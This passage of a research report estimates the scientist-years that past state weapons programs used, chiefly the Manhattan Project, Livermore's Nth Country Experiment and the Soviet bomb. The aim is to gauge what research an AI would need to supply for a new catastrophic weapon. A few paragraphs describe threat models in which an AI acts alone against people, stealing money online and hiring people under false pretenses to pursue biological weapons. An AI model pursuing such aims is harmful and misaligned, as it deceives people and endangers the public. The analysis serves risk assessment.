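# State weapons programs as a measure of the research needed for new catastrophic weapons

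## Why count the labor behind a weapon

Weapons of mass destruction are nuclear, biological and chemical weapons that can kill very large numbers of people at once. *Revolution or Evolution* (Zarka, 2026), a guide for diplomats, lists their traditional requirements as physical materials and equipment, specialised facilities, and human expertise. Artificial intelligence most directly affects the expertise. In some scenarios of AI catastrophe, an AI system, or a group of people using one, works out how to make a weapon that nobody has made before, and then somebody makes it. Those scenarios make an unstated assumption about how much research such a weapon takes. What would an AI have to be able to do to supply that research?

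Numbers for the supply of AI labor are easy to find. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay predicting a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarizes the essay as saying that this country's output could range from words and videos to biological agents or weapons systems. Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI* quotes its description of the country as 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, who take ten cognitive actions for every one a human takes. Evidence about existing systems is more modest. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), by October 2025 AI "co-scientists" could carry out particular research workflows, such as designing experiments, that had taken teams of experts weeks or months.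 The same report calls the evidence on biological weapons limited and contested.

Fifty million researchers may be a thousand times what a new weapon needs, or barely enough. Knowing which requires an estimate of how much research a new weapon takes. One way to estimate this is to count the scientists, money and years that earlier weapons programs used.

### Reasoning from past programs

There are no records of the labor needed to build a weapon that does not yet exist. When forecasters lack direct data, they often use a reference class, a set of past cases, to estimate something about a new one. For example, an engineer can estimate how long a bridge will take by adding up the tasks in the plan or by checking how long the last twenty bridges took. Past bridges differ from the new one in many ways, but their times include delays from strikes, floods and redesigns that plans leave out.

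The reference class for catastrophic weapons is small because states are the only actors known to have turned new science into weapons on this scale. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) counts 15 countries with known biological weapons programs in the twentieth century. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that all five major powers of the Second World War attempted an atomic bomb, which makes the episode something of a natural experiment. Only the American program delivered one before the war ended, but the failed programs belong in the class too. Private groups have achieved less. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money, but *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, recounts how its attempts at biological weapons failed because its members did not understand the agents they were working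 with, even though those agents were already well known to science.

Headcounts from past state programs give a baseline for measuring any fall in the labor a weapon requires. A fair objection to using them is that they may overstate what a future group would need. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* argues that the larger danger may come from terrorists or disturbed individuals, because AI and biotechnology will spread abilities that go far beyond those of the Cold War programs.

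Martin and Halina, two historians and philosophers of science, object in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that people who invoke the project borrow its authority and aura of success, and that the comparison narrows how everyone discusses the problem. They are criticizing the idea of a crash program to build AI, so only part of their objection applies to weapons. Ord also lists ways in which future technologies will differ from the bomb, among them that the ones he has in mind are not weapons and that the world is not on the brink of total war. The first difference doesn't apply when the technology being estimated is a weapon, but the second still does. Because there are so few past state weapons programs to compare, each from an unusual moment, they can support little more than a rough order-of-magnitude estimate.

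### Researchers and everyone else

A scientist-year, the unit for research labor, is one trained researcher working full time for one year. Ten researchers working full time for three years contribute 30 scientist-years. A chemist working half time for sixty years contributes the same number, because the unit measures the amount of labor regardless of its pace.

Research labor is work spent finding out how to make a weapon. Production labor is work spent on construction, materials, manufacturing and running plants. Published figures for a program often give only its total staff, which includes both kinds of labor and can greatly overstate the research.

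A hypothetical four-year program employs 300 researchers throughout, and for the last three years it also employs 5,000 builders, technicians and plant operators.

- Research labor: 300 × 4 = 1,200 scientist-years.
- Production labor: 5,000 × 3 = 15,000 worker-years.

Someone who knows only the program's peak staff of 5,300 and multiplies it by four years gets 21,200 person-years, nearly 18 times the 1,200 scientist-years actually spent on research. An AI that supplied all 1,200 scientist-years would replace about 7 percent of the program's labor, and the other 93 percent would still need people or machines on site.

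The invented proportion is close to a real one, at least in money. Ord puts all the theoretical and practical scientific work of the Manhattan Project at 8 percent of its cost. That figure understates the scientists' share of the difficulty. Ord separates "insight", the sudden progress that very talented individuals can produce, from "grind", the steady progress that money and less skilled labor can buy. In his judgment, no country could have added many elite scientists between the discovery of fission and the end of the war. An AI that supplied research labor might therefore relieve the tightest constraint on a program without removing most of its cost.

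Counting scientist-years also gives a year of routine measurement the same weight as a year in which someone has the decisive idea. And the data are poor. There is no precise count of scientist-years even for the Manhattan Project because, as Ord notes, it took no careful census of its scientists.

### New weapons and known ones

A weapon is novel if, when the effort to build it began, nobody had shown that it could work. The atomic bomb was novel for the Americans in 1942, but not for any government after August 1945.

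Ord describes the feasibility of the atomic bomb as one of the most important secrets of the war, although it amounts to one bit of information. Before Hiroshima, a government did not know how much money a bomb would take, or whether the work would last years or decades. It was like a bidder in an all-pay auction, where the losers also pay, because it would lose whatever it had committed if the sum proved too small. The Soviet Union scaled up its own program immediately after Hiroshima.

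The labor behind a novel weapon includes finding out whether it can be built and pursuing dead ends, much of which a later program can skip. This difference between inventing a weapon and reproducing one also matters for AI systems. Much current concern is about AI helping with known weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* observes that protocols for biological weapons may already be public and that AI can make such guidance more detailed, tailored and accessible. To invent a novel weapon, an AI would have to do research whose outcome nobody can check in advance against an existing example.

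Novelty also comes in degrees. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) argues that the American government could have spent 0.4, 4 or even 40 percent of national income on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and would probably still have had no bomb by 1935. The basic science was immature, and nobody had yet broken the problem into parts that engineers could work on. The paper calls this property of a problem its "surface area", meaning how readily it divides into pieces that many people can work on at the same time. When the surface area is small, a thousand extra researchers would mostly be waiting for a theoretical breakthrough. A count that starts in 1942 therefore measures the labor the bomb required given the physics of 1942. Starting ten years earlier would have required a different amount, possibly more than any budget could fund.

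### An AI alone, or people with an AI

Amodei's essay, as Gizmodo reports it, lists "autonomy risks", in which the AI itself acts against people, separately from "misuse for destruction", in which people direct the AI. Both kinds of actor may need the same research, but they start with very different amounts of other resources, such as labor, money, places to work, and legal cover (the ability to buy materials and employ staff without the police taking an interest).

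A government has the staff, money, sites and legal cover that a weapons program needs. AI adds research labor to a state's existing program, and the useful measure is uplift, the gain over what the program could do without the AI. A private group may have some staff and money, but it must hide its sites and has no legal cover. It may also lack the AI. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, a problem profile from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, says terrorists or rogue states are less likely to have access to an AI able to create new weapons of mass destruction, because large companies and governments such as those of the United States and China will probably control such systems. It acknowledges that a group might steal a model, defeat its safeguards, or use one whose weights are public.

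An AI acting alone would have plenty of research labor but none of a state's other resources. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed the researcher Carl Shulman on this point. Shulman replied that such an AI could steal money online and hire people under false pretenses, but he conceded that tens of billions of stolen dollars would not build a nation-scale military. He expects it to favor projects that need a lot of knowledge and little equipment, and he names biological weapons as the weapons of mass destruction that depend least on large physical facilities. If he is right, counting scientist-years matters most for biological weapons, because research makes up a larger share of the work needed to build them.

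### How writers on AI risk use the comparison

State weapons programs appear often in this literature, usually to illustrate speed. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI that can replace human researchers would probably compress a century of technological progress into a decade. They illustrate this by replaying the years since 1925 at ten times the pace. In this version, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926 and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. A later passage lists possible destructive technologies: new biological weapons, swarms of tiny drones, vastly larger nuclear arsenals, and atomically precise manufacturing, which would assemble objects molecule by molecule. They infer from the general acceleration that the yearly risk of a global catastrophe would rise significantly and stay high for many years.

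MacAskill and Moorhouse give no labor figure for any of these weapons. They do estimate research effort for technology as a whole, and suggest that a 10,000-fold increase in AI's contribution would be enough to produce a century of technological progress in a decade, after allowing for experiments and equipment. That estimate doesn't show whether a given weapon would arrive early or late in the decade. Their three-month Manhattan Project is a thought experiment in which construction speeds up along with physics. They expect the real acceleration to be uneven, and slower wherever research depends on expensive or lengthy experiments.

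*AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that AI labor can make a weapon cheap if technical expertise accounts for most of its cost. Nuclear weapons would stay expensive even if the advice were free, because they would still require enrichment and large-scale manufacturing. This is in effect the distinction between research and production labor. The essay adds that the AI software itself is getting cheaper, and concludes that the means of mass destruction would spread quickly unless governments step in first. But it doesn't estimate the scientist-years in either kind of labor, so the claim that expertise dominates the cost of a particular weapon remains a matter of judgment. 80,000 Hours also relies on calendar time, noting that only twelve years separated the first theory of nuclear weapons from their use, without counting the people who worked in those years.

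Shulman comes closest to an actual count, saying that the Soviet biological weapons program had "something like 50,000 people." That figure covers the whole staff, not only scientists. He says they did not develop very much with the technology of their day, whereas biology after a great expansion of AI thinking would be far more potent. He is using the program as an example of how little a large workforce achieves when the underlying science is weak, which is a reason to be cautious about using a headcount to measure the labor a weapon requires.

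### Difficulty, minimum effort and effort spent

Even if the archives gave a clear count of the scientist-years behind a weapon, a reader could take it to measure how difficult the weapon was to develop, the least effort that would have produced it, or the effort the program happened to use. These three quantities can differ widely.

Ord grades the difficulty of each step toward the bomb from "easy" to "extreme", based on how long the step took, how many rival programs failed at it, and the particulars of the case. He gives little weight to labor, and the discovery of fission shows why. Physicists had been splitting uranium atoms in the laboratory since 1934, but for four years they misread the results as new, heavier elements. The step was hard even though it involved very few people and very little money, and the correct explanation was simple once someone had it.

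Minimum effort is the labor a team would have needed if it had made no wrong turns. Payroll records show only the effort actually spent, which is normally higher. The American program pursued a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb at the same time and finished the first of each within three days of each other. According to Ord, the uranium process cost about three times as much as the plutonium process, so with perfect foresight the planners could have dropped it and saved roughly three quarters of the combined cost. But they were at war and could not know this in advance, so they funded both in case one failed.

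Spending can also understate the work a weapon required. Martin and Halina stress that the Manhattan Project drew on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics, none of which appears in its accounts. A new weapons program has the same advantage only if the science it relies on is equally mature. Otherwise, it will need research that the Manhattan Project did not have to fund.

Ideally, an AI's ability would be judged against the minimum effort needed to develop the weapon from today's science, plus an allowance for wrong turns, since the AI would have no more hindsight than the planners of 1942. The surviving records show the effort actually spent. Estimating the ability an AI would need from these records means subtracting effort due to duplicated routes and wartime haste, and adding the effort needed to discover any science that the earlier program inherited but the new one would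 lack.

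## The Manhattan Project, 1939 to 1945

The Manhattan Project was the United States Army's program to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. Britain and Canada contributed scientists and earlier research. The project is the natural first case for measuring the research labor behind a new weapon because it left detailed records of its spending and staff.

### From fission to the Trinity test

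Chemists in Berlin discovered fission at the end of 1938, and the news reached physicists elsewhere in January 1939. A fission bomb would need fissile material, either enriched uranium or plutonium, and nobody yet knew how to make either in quantity. According to *Trinity by the Numbers* (Lewis, 2021), American work concentrated on that problem until the end of 1941, because a weapon design would have been of little use without the material.

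In 1941 the British government shared a report that gave encouraging early results on whether a bomb was feasible. In the summer of 1942 the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley, who concluded that a bomb would work but would take a major scientific and technical effort to build. A government committee then recommended going ahead, and President Roosevelt approved. The Army set up the Manhattan Project that summer and soon put General Leslie Groves in charge.

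The project had three main sites. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, enriched uranium. Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium in reactors. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the bombs. Oppenheimer and a few of his staff arrived there on 15 March 1943, when the laboratory was still unfinished, according to its official history, *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961). Twenty-eight months later, on 16 July 1945, the laboratory exploded a plutonium device in the New Mexico desert in the Trinity test. American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August.

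Those 28 months were the end of a longer effort. Trinity came six and a half years after the news of fission, and the scientists who came to Los Alamos brought four years of research with them. They also brought equipment, including a cyclotron on loan from Harvard. According to Hawkins and colleagues, this equipment let experiments start much earlier than they otherwise could have.

### Where the money went

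*The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein 2013) breaks down spending to the end of 1945 by site. The table's last column gives the share of each sum spent on plant rather than operations. The original accounts don't define those terms, but Wellerstein's best guess is that "plant" means construction and large one-off purchases, and "operations" means everyday costs such as wages and electricity.

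| Site or activity | Spending, $ million | Share of total | Of which plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (uranium enrichment) | 1,188.4 | 63% | 74% |
| Hanford (plutonium) | 390.1 | 21% | 87% |
| Special operating materials, mostly uranium | 103.4 | 5% | 20% |
| Los Alamos (bomb design) | 74.1 | 4% | 50% |
| Separate research and development | 69.7 | 4% | 91% |
| Government overhead | 37.3 | 2% | 61% |
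| Heavy water plants | 26.8 | 1% | 59% |
| **Total** | **1,889.6** | **100%** | **73%** |

Brookings, a Washington research institute, gives the same site totals, but both sources took them from one official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, so their agreement is not an independent check. Los Alamos and the separate research line add up to just under 8 percent, which matches Ord's figure for the scientific work.

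Brookings also calculates an average cost of $5 billion per bomb, dividing about $20 billion, in 1996 dollars, by the four devices the project had produced by August 1945. That average is easy to misread because it spreads the cost of an entire production system over its first four devices. As Wellerstein points out, nearly three quarters of the money built a weapons industry, and a fifth bomb would have cost far less than that average.

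### Three ways to count the workforce

The usual figure for the project's size is about 125,000 people. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, traces it to a once-secret personnel report, which records a peak of 125,310 employees in June 1944, less than two years after the project began. Wellerstein also uses a graph in the report to put the total number of people hired up to December 1946 at about 610,000, nearly five times the peak.

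The two numbers differ because people kept leaving. On average, 20 percent of construction workers at Hanford and 17 percent at Oak Ridge left each month. Many who resigned from Hanford cited illness, another job or poor conditions, and only 2 percent complained about wages. Turnover was lower among the people who ran the Oak Ridge plants, at 6.6 percent a month.

Wellerstein estimated how many people it took to make the wartime bombs by assuming a turnover of about 17 percent a month for the whole project and excluding everyone hired after August 1945. This gave around 485,000 people, or about one American in 250. He acknowledges that some people may have been counted more than once because they left and were rehired.

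Neither the peak nor the cumulative count measures the amount of labor. Suppose a construction job lasts a year and 17 percent of the workers in such jobs leave each month. On average, about three people will hold the job during the year, so it adds one to the peak count, three to the cumulative count and one person-year to the labor total. The peak count is useful for judging how hard a workforce is to house or hide, and the cumulative count for judging the risk to secrecy, since everyone who worked on the project might talk.

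Wellerstein doesn't give a total in person-years, but his assumptions imply one:

- Hires to August 1945: 485,000.
- Hires that filled new jobs on the way to the peak: 125,310.
- Hires that replaced someone who had left: about 360,000.
- At 17 percent a month, that many replacements implies about 2.1 million person-months of work.
- Divided by 12, this is roughly 176,000 person-years.

The result depends heavily on the turnover rate, and a lower rate would raise it. It must still fall well below 376,000, the figure for a project that kept its peak staff for three full years, because activity rose and fell steeply. According to monthly figures that the historian Stan Norris posted in reply to Wellerstein, spending was $16 million in 1942, $345 million in 1943, $939 million in 1944 and $610 million in 1945.

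### Estimating the research labor

Without a census of the project's scientists, we can only estimate their share of those person-years. We can start from headcounts or from the research budget.

Figures from Hawkins and colleagues give a rough headcount at Los Alamos. The planners expected a scientific staff of about 100. The total staff doubled about every nine months and reached 2,231 in May 1945. Of these, 1,109 were civilians, among whom scientists were the predominant group. Another 1,055 were soldiers in the Special Engineer Detachment, which let the Army keep drafted technical workers on the project. Of these soldiers, 29 percent had college degrees.

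- Soldiers with degrees, counted here as scientists: 1,055 × 29% ≈ 306.
- Civilian scientists, if they made up 30 to 60 percent of civilians: 333 to 665.
- All scientists in May 1945: about 640 to 970.
- Average number over the 28 months, if it rose in a straight line from 100: 370 to 535.
- Multiplied by 28 months, or 2.33 years: about 860 to 1,250 scientist-years.

If the number of scientists instead grew by repeated doubling, as the total staff did, fewer worked there in the early months, and the estimates fall to about 680 and 890 scientist-years. Los Alamos therefore used roughly 700 to 1,250 scientist-years.

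The official history of Los Alamos has no comparable headcounts for the university laboratories, such as those at Chicago and Berkeley, so their scientist-years have to be estimated from spending. The separate budget line for research and the Clinton Laboratories, a research center at Oak Ridge that cost $26.9 million, together received 1.3 times as much as Los Alamos. At the same cost per scientist, they would add 900 to 1,600 scientist-years. But universities already had buildings and didn't need a new town, so each dollar may have bought up to twice as much research. Allowing for that, the headcount method gives a total of 1,600 to 4,500 scientist-years.

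The budget method requires a cost per researcher, and the best available figure is a salary. Hawkins and colleagues report that the government virtually froze pay above $400 a month, or $4,800 a year. Many younger scientists earned less than this, and a few senior ones earned more.

- Research spending at Los Alamos, the Clinton Laboratories and the separate research line: $170.7 million.
- Running costs, if plant took half of the money, as it did at Los Alamos: $85.3 million.
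- Divided by $4,800: enough for about 17,800 salaries for one year.
- Scientists' part of this, if they made up 29 to 43 percent of staff, as in the Los Alamos estimate: 5,100 to 7,700.
- If pay took between one third and two thirds of running costs: about 1,700 to 5,100 scientist-years.

The second step applies the Los Alamos proportion to all research. The separate research line is recorded as 91 percent plant, which is hard to believe for laboratories whose main expense should have been people. The spending figures also run to December 1945, more than five months after Trinity, which inflates the result a little.

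The two ranges are close, but both rely on the same guess about the share of scientists at Los Alamos, so they are not independent. A fair estimate is about 3,000 scientist-years, with a plausible range of 1,500 to 6,000. That equals about 1,300 scientists working for the whole 28 months. It is also between 1 and 3 percent of the project's total labor, which is less than research's share of the cost.

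This estimate leaves out the prewar physics, most of the American work before 1942, and the British research that preceded the two countries' collaboration. The largest omission is probably the industrial engineers who worked out how to build and run the plants. The estimate misses them because their pay is in the budgets for Oak Ridge and Hanford. Wellerstein considers the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering know-how the really hard part of the project. If 2 percent of the project's person-years went into solving such problems, counting them would more than double the estimate.

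### The plutonium problem of 1944

Los Alamos began with two ideas for setting off a bomb. The simpler was the gun method, which fires one piece of fissile material at another, and the laboratory expected to use it for both uranium and plutonium. In the summer of 1944, its physicists measured samples of plutonium from the reactor at Oak Ridge and found that the atoms split spontaneously too often for the gun method to work. This left implosion for plutonium, a much harder method that uses conventional explosives to compress the material.

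Hawkins and colleagues describe implosion before then as a difficult but rewarding alternative. Now it was the only way to get any use out of Hanford, which would cost $390 million by the end of 1945. In August 1944, Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory, creating one division for explosives and another for the physics of implosion. He built them largely from groups in the ordnance and experimental physics divisions. The chemists and physicists who had been working on the plutonium gun moved to implosion, but the work needed more people, so recruiters went to the project's other sites. Work on the uranium gun continued as before.

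The new problem also needed different skills. Most of the senior staff were nuclear physicists with little experience of how materials flow under extreme pressure. Hawkins and colleagues credit two consultants, the British physicist Geoffrey Taylor and the mathematician John von Neumann, with much of the missing physical understanding. By early 1945 the work had so many interdependent parts that Oppenheimer's senior staff formed a "Cowpuncher Committee" to oversee it. They froze the implosion design in April and tested it in July, eleven months after the reorganization.

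The laboratory recovered this quickly partly because a few people had been working on implosion since 1943, when it looked unnecessary. Their early work would have counted as a dead end if the gun method had succeeded. More scientists probably could not have discovered the problem much sooner, because the measurement required plutonium from a reactor, and fissile material from the production sites began to reach Los Alamos only in the spring of 1944.

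### Waiting for fissile material

From the beginning, Los Alamos had to have the bomb ready by the time the plants had made enough material for one. For most of 1943, its scientists didn't know when that would be. Groves kept the sites apart for secrecy, and the production estimates that reached Los Alamos were vague and contradictory. Hawkins and colleagues report that the laboratory's governing board called scheduling impossible under those conditions. Oppenheimer finally got permission to visit the Oak Ridge plants in November 1943.

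The supply of uranium clearly determined when the uranium bomb was ready. Its design was frozen in February 1945, but the last of its uranium arrived only at the end of July. The team in the Pacific had the bomb ready on 2 August, within four days of receiving everything, but bad weather delayed the attack until the 6th. An extra year of research at Los Alamos beforehand could have brought the attack forward by only days.

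For the plutonium bomb, the research and the supply of material were ready at closer to the same time. Large quantities of plutonium began to arrive from Hanford in April 1945, the month in which the designers froze the design of the implosion bomb. Another six months of research would have left the plutonium in storage, while a design finished six months earlier would have had to wait for enough plutonium.

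### Paying for several routes at once

The planners funded both the uranium and plutonium routes to a bomb, and alternatives within each. At Oak Ridge they built three plants that enriched uranium by different methods, at a combined cost of about $1 billion. They also spent $27 million on heavy water plants as a backup in case the graphite in the Hanford reactors performed badly. The graphite performed well, and the project made little use of the heavy water during the war.

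This money bought a better chance of succeeding quickly. If each of three methods takes two years to try and has an even chance of working, a planner who tries them one at a time might spend six years before finding one that works. Trying all three together costs up to three times as much, but it gives an 87.5 percent chance of success after two years. The real odds were less favorable, because a shortage of labor or copper would have hurt every method at once. Trying several methods together still makes sense when a delay would be worse than paying for a redundant factory, as the American government believed it would be in 1942.

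Los Alamos worked the same way on a smaller scale. It developed two types of bomb, and when it had to drop its alternative implosion designs in 1945 to meet the schedule, a team at the California Institute of Technology took on a standby program. The buying office also put speed ahead of price. From May 1945, it could use a special cargo plane from anywhere in the country for its most urgent orders.

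The records don't divide scientists' time by route, so it is unclear how much of the research went into duplicate routes. Only a state is likely to have the resources to pay for duplicates. A group that could afford only one route would have to choose correctly or accept a longer wait.

### Computers, human and mechanical

Much of the research consisted of arithmetic. Lewis explains that the theorists relied heavily on numerical calculation because fissile material was too scarce and expensive to test their ideas on freely. At the time, a "computer" was a person who calculated for a living. The computing group at Los Alamos started in the spring of 1943 with about a dozen volunteers, many of them married to scientists and several with degrees in mathematics or science. Groves encouraged hiring such volunteers because they needed no extra housing or background checks.

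Mary Frankel, the group's first supervisor, broke each problem into single operations and wrote a sheet of instructions. Five or six people with desk calculators then worked through the sheets in a four-hour shift. Most problems took from part of a day to a few days.

By the autumn of 1943 this was too slow for the hardest problems, and the laboratory ordered punched-card machines from IBM. These machines, which businesses used for accounting, stored numbers as holes in cards. Each machine did one kind of job, such as sorting or multiplying, and operators carried the cards between them. *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project* (Archer, 2021) dates their delivery to 4 April 1944. IBM could not send anyone to install them because of secrecy, so three physicists, including Richard Feynman, began assembling them.

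Feynman then arranged a race between the machines and the human computers. The people kept pace for a couple of days, until they tired. According to Archer, the machines finished that first calculation in May. Los Alamos National Laboratory says the first implosion calculation took three months, which doesn't fit with a finish in May. It credits Feynman with later cutting the time to under three weeks.

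The biggest improvement came from the operators, who were mostly soldiers and had not been told what the calculations were for. Feynman got permission to tell them, probably in March 1945. They then began using idle machines to run up to three problems at once, with a different color of card for each. Output rose from less than one problem a month to 12 in the four months from April to July. The last new machines had come into use in November 1944, so most of this gain came from better organization.

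The calculations still required people after machines took over the arithmetic. Archer names 21 machine operators and considers the list incomplete, and physicists still had to choose the equations, plan the steps and interpret the results. More machines didn't always help. IBM set up a second facility at Columbia University in May 1945 to work on another problem for Los Alamos, but the laboratory ended the effort because its theorists could solve the equations faster analytically. Lewis writes that many histories stop mentioning the human computers once the machines arrive, partly because enthusiasts for machine computing wrote the early accounts. But the human group worked on problems from across the laboratory throughout the war and continued until the mid-1950s.

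### Industry or scarce talent

According to Wellerstein, the bomb was arguably more an achievement of industrial production than of scientific research. About 80 percent of the money went to plants for fissile material. He also points to Germany, where the scientists were wrong about several things but not far behind in their general understanding. Germany had no bomb because it never came close to an industrial program. Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that without scientists there would have been no bomb, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb."

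In Wellerstein's view, secrecy is one reason for the popular emphasis on physics. The government could publish much of the basic science because physicists around the world already knew it, but it kept the engineering of the plants out of official accounts. Histories based on these accounts would make the scientists look more important than the factories.

Ord, by contrast, judges that no country could have added many elite scientists during the war. The British experience gives this view some support. Hawkins and colleagues write that Britain could not attempt a program on the American scale because other war work had taken so many of its physicists and so much of its industry. Britain eventually sent many of its scientists to American laboratories.

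According to its hiring records, Los Alamos had more trouble finding junior scientists and senior technicians, whom the Army was drafting, than senior scientists. It needed only a few senior scientists, its staff usually knew them already, and many were eager to come. Hawkins and colleagues also report that a lack of housing constantly hampered recruitment. Scientists did not come for high pay, since the government held down their salaries even in months when it was spending $100 million on the project. Because a top-priority program could take the best physicists from other work, their scarcity limited the number of such programs a country could run more than it limited this one.

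The budget can't settle the dispute, because an expensive part of a project is not necessarily the part that delays it. The timing of the bombs is better evidence. The uranium bomb was delayed for months by the production of its material, so industry determined when it was ready. In the summer of 1944, research was the greater risk to the plutonium bomb, because a very expensive plant was about to make a material that nobody knew how to use. Talent also mattered at the beginning. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the Berkeley meeting of 1942 involved only nine physicists, and its conclusions helped persuade the government to start spending.

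## Repeating a known weapon: Livermore, the Soviet Union and Iraq

After August 1945, any government that wanted an atomic bomb knew that one was possible and roughly how long the Americans had taken. If the Manhattan Project's scientists spent most of their time finding out whether and how a bomb could work, later programs should have needed far fewer scientists. Three later efforts help test this. An American laboratory asked a few young physicists to design a bomb from published sources. The Soviet Union copied an American design that its spies had obtained. Iraq worked in secret for about ten years but had not built a weapon when a war ended its program.

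### The Nth Country Experiment

By the early 1960s, American analysts were worried about the "Nth country problem", the prospect that an unknown number of additional states would acquire nuclear weapons. In May 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed weapons for the American government, began an experiment to see how hard it would be for such a state to design one. Most of what we know about the experiment comes from documents obtained and published by the National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington. Government reviewers cut most of the design details.

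David Dobson, who had studied nuclear physics at Berkeley, and David Pipkorn, who had studied solids at Illinois, agreed to work on the problem half time. Robert Selden, who had studied liquid helium at Wisconsin, joined them in March 1965. All three had finished their doctorates in 1964. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) reports that they arrived with no training in several of the subjects they would need and little knowledge of reactors. But James Frank, the weapons designer who coordinated the experiment, placed them in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same.

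They could read anything unclassified, including the reports in Livermore's library. They could also request calculations and experiments, which the laboratory's staff carried out using only published techniques. Every question and answer had to be in writing, because the organizers feared that a facial expression might give a hint.

The usual figure for the work is three man-years, and Frank (1967), in *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*, confirms it. The summary also divides the time among the three men:

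- Dobson, a quarter of his time from May 1964 to December 1965: about 0.4 man-years.
- Pipkorn, half his time over the same period: about 0.8.
- Selden, full time for the last six months of that period: 0.5.
- Dobson at half time and Selden at full time during 1966: 1.5.
- Total: about 3.2 man-years, which the summary rounds to three.

The three man-years included paperwork. In the 1967 summary, the designers estimated that their final report took half a man-year. Two years later, Dobson and colleagues wrote that the report and other documentation had taken almost half of the three man-years, though this may include the written exchanges with the laboratory. The design itself took about 1.5 to 2.5 man-years, depending on which estimate is right.

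A real program might have needed less time. The designers chose the harder of the two types of bomb used in 1945, partly because they found the problem more appealing, and they believed they could have finished the other much sooner. Two Livermore physicists who reviewed the work remarked that a government might have cared more about quick results. But the three man-years exclude the time of the laboratory staff who ran the calculations and answered the designers' questions.

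The designers submitted their final design in December 1966. Livermore's experts assessed it on paper, calling this a "test", and the experiment formally ended on 10 April 1967. The goal had been a credible design with a "militarily significant" yield, for which the rules had no numerical definition. The laboratory judged that the design met this goal. Dobson later recalled Frank telling them that the bomb would have been about as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The judgment came from experienced weapons designers, but it remains a prediction because nobody built the device.

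### What the exercise left out

According to Frank's summary, a country that wants a small stockpile faces two technical problems: making the fissile material and designing the weapon. The experiment covered only design, and the organizers also excluded engineering and fabrication.

An appendix to the summary gives a rough idea of what was missing. It estimates that a reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run, including the pay of several hundred people. If "several hundred" means 300, the plants would use a hundred times as much labor in one year as the whole design effort. That counts only the operators, not the people who would first have to build the plants and solve the engineering problems.

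Los Alamos used roughly 700 to 1,250 scientist-years, but that total covers more than design. Los Alamos also measured the properties of new materials, made the parts, ran a full-scale test and prepared two types of bomb for use. The several-hundredfold difference in labor therefore doesn't show how much design work was saved by knowing a bomb was possible. Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden declined to compare the two technical efforts, but they noted two advantages they had over the wartime scientists, who worked with some of the best physicists in the world. The three knew that a bomb would work, and they could read a large literature on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors published since 1945.

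The experiment can't separate the advantage of knowing that a bomb was possible from that of having twenty years of publications that a physicist in 1942 lacked. It also can't show how far a design on paper would have carried a government with no weapons laboratory of its own. Frank thought that even stolen blueprints would convey only some basic facts, and that understanding was much harder to transfer. The Soviet program was close to a test of this view.

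### The Soviet bomb, 1945 to 1949

Soviet science was in a good position to repeat the American work. Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, describes a strong school of nuclear physics before the war, with four national conferences between 1933 and 1939 and the first cyclotron in Europe. According to the encyclopedia article *Soviet atomic bomb project*, Georgy Flyorov, a physicist serving in the air force, noticed during the war that American, British and German scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear physics and concluded that they must be working on it in secret.

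A Soviet government decree of September 1942 restarted work on uranium, but the project stayed small during the war. After Hiroshima, Stalin made it the country's first priority, and in August 1945 he created a Special Committee to run it under Lavrentiy Beria, his security chief. The historian Артёмов (2020), in *Слагаемые успеха советского Атомного проекта*, describes an early argument about how closely to follow the Americans. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa wanted an independent route because he believed a country that only followed its competitors would never catch up with them. Beria and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, thought an independent route would raise the risk of failure and delay the bomb indefinitely, and Stalin agreed. In June 1946 the USSR Council of Ministers' *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons* (1946) assigned a new design bureau to produce two bombs,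 analogues of the American plutonium and uranium weapons.

The size of the Soviet workforce is uncertain. Wellerstein mentions estimates of about 600,000 people for the whole effort, close to the American total in both number and share of the population, but he gives no source. Artemov and Vodichev (2023), in *Staffing and Recruiting in the USSR Nuclear Project*, report more than 700,000 employees, including builders, but that figure is for the mid-1950s, when the industry was already producing weapons in series.

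David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the standard history in English, quotes an American intelligence estimate for 1950 that is more useful here because it divides the workforce by activity, separating research from the rest.

| Activity | People, 1950 |
|---|---|
| Uranium mining, in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe | 255,000 to 361,000 |
| Construction | 50,000 to 60,000 |
| Production | 20,000 to 30,000 |
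| Research | 5,000 to 8,000 |
| **Total** | **330,000 to 460,000** |

Research accounts for less than 2 percent of the total, within the 1 to 3 percent estimated for the Manhattan Project. A rough count of scientist-years follows from the research row:

- Research staff, if it grew in a straight line from almost nothing in August 1945: an average of 2,500 to 4,000 people.
- Over four years: 10,000 to 16,000 person-years.
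- Scientists' part, if they made up 29 to 43 percent of staff as at Los Alamos: about 2,900 to 6,900 scientist-years.

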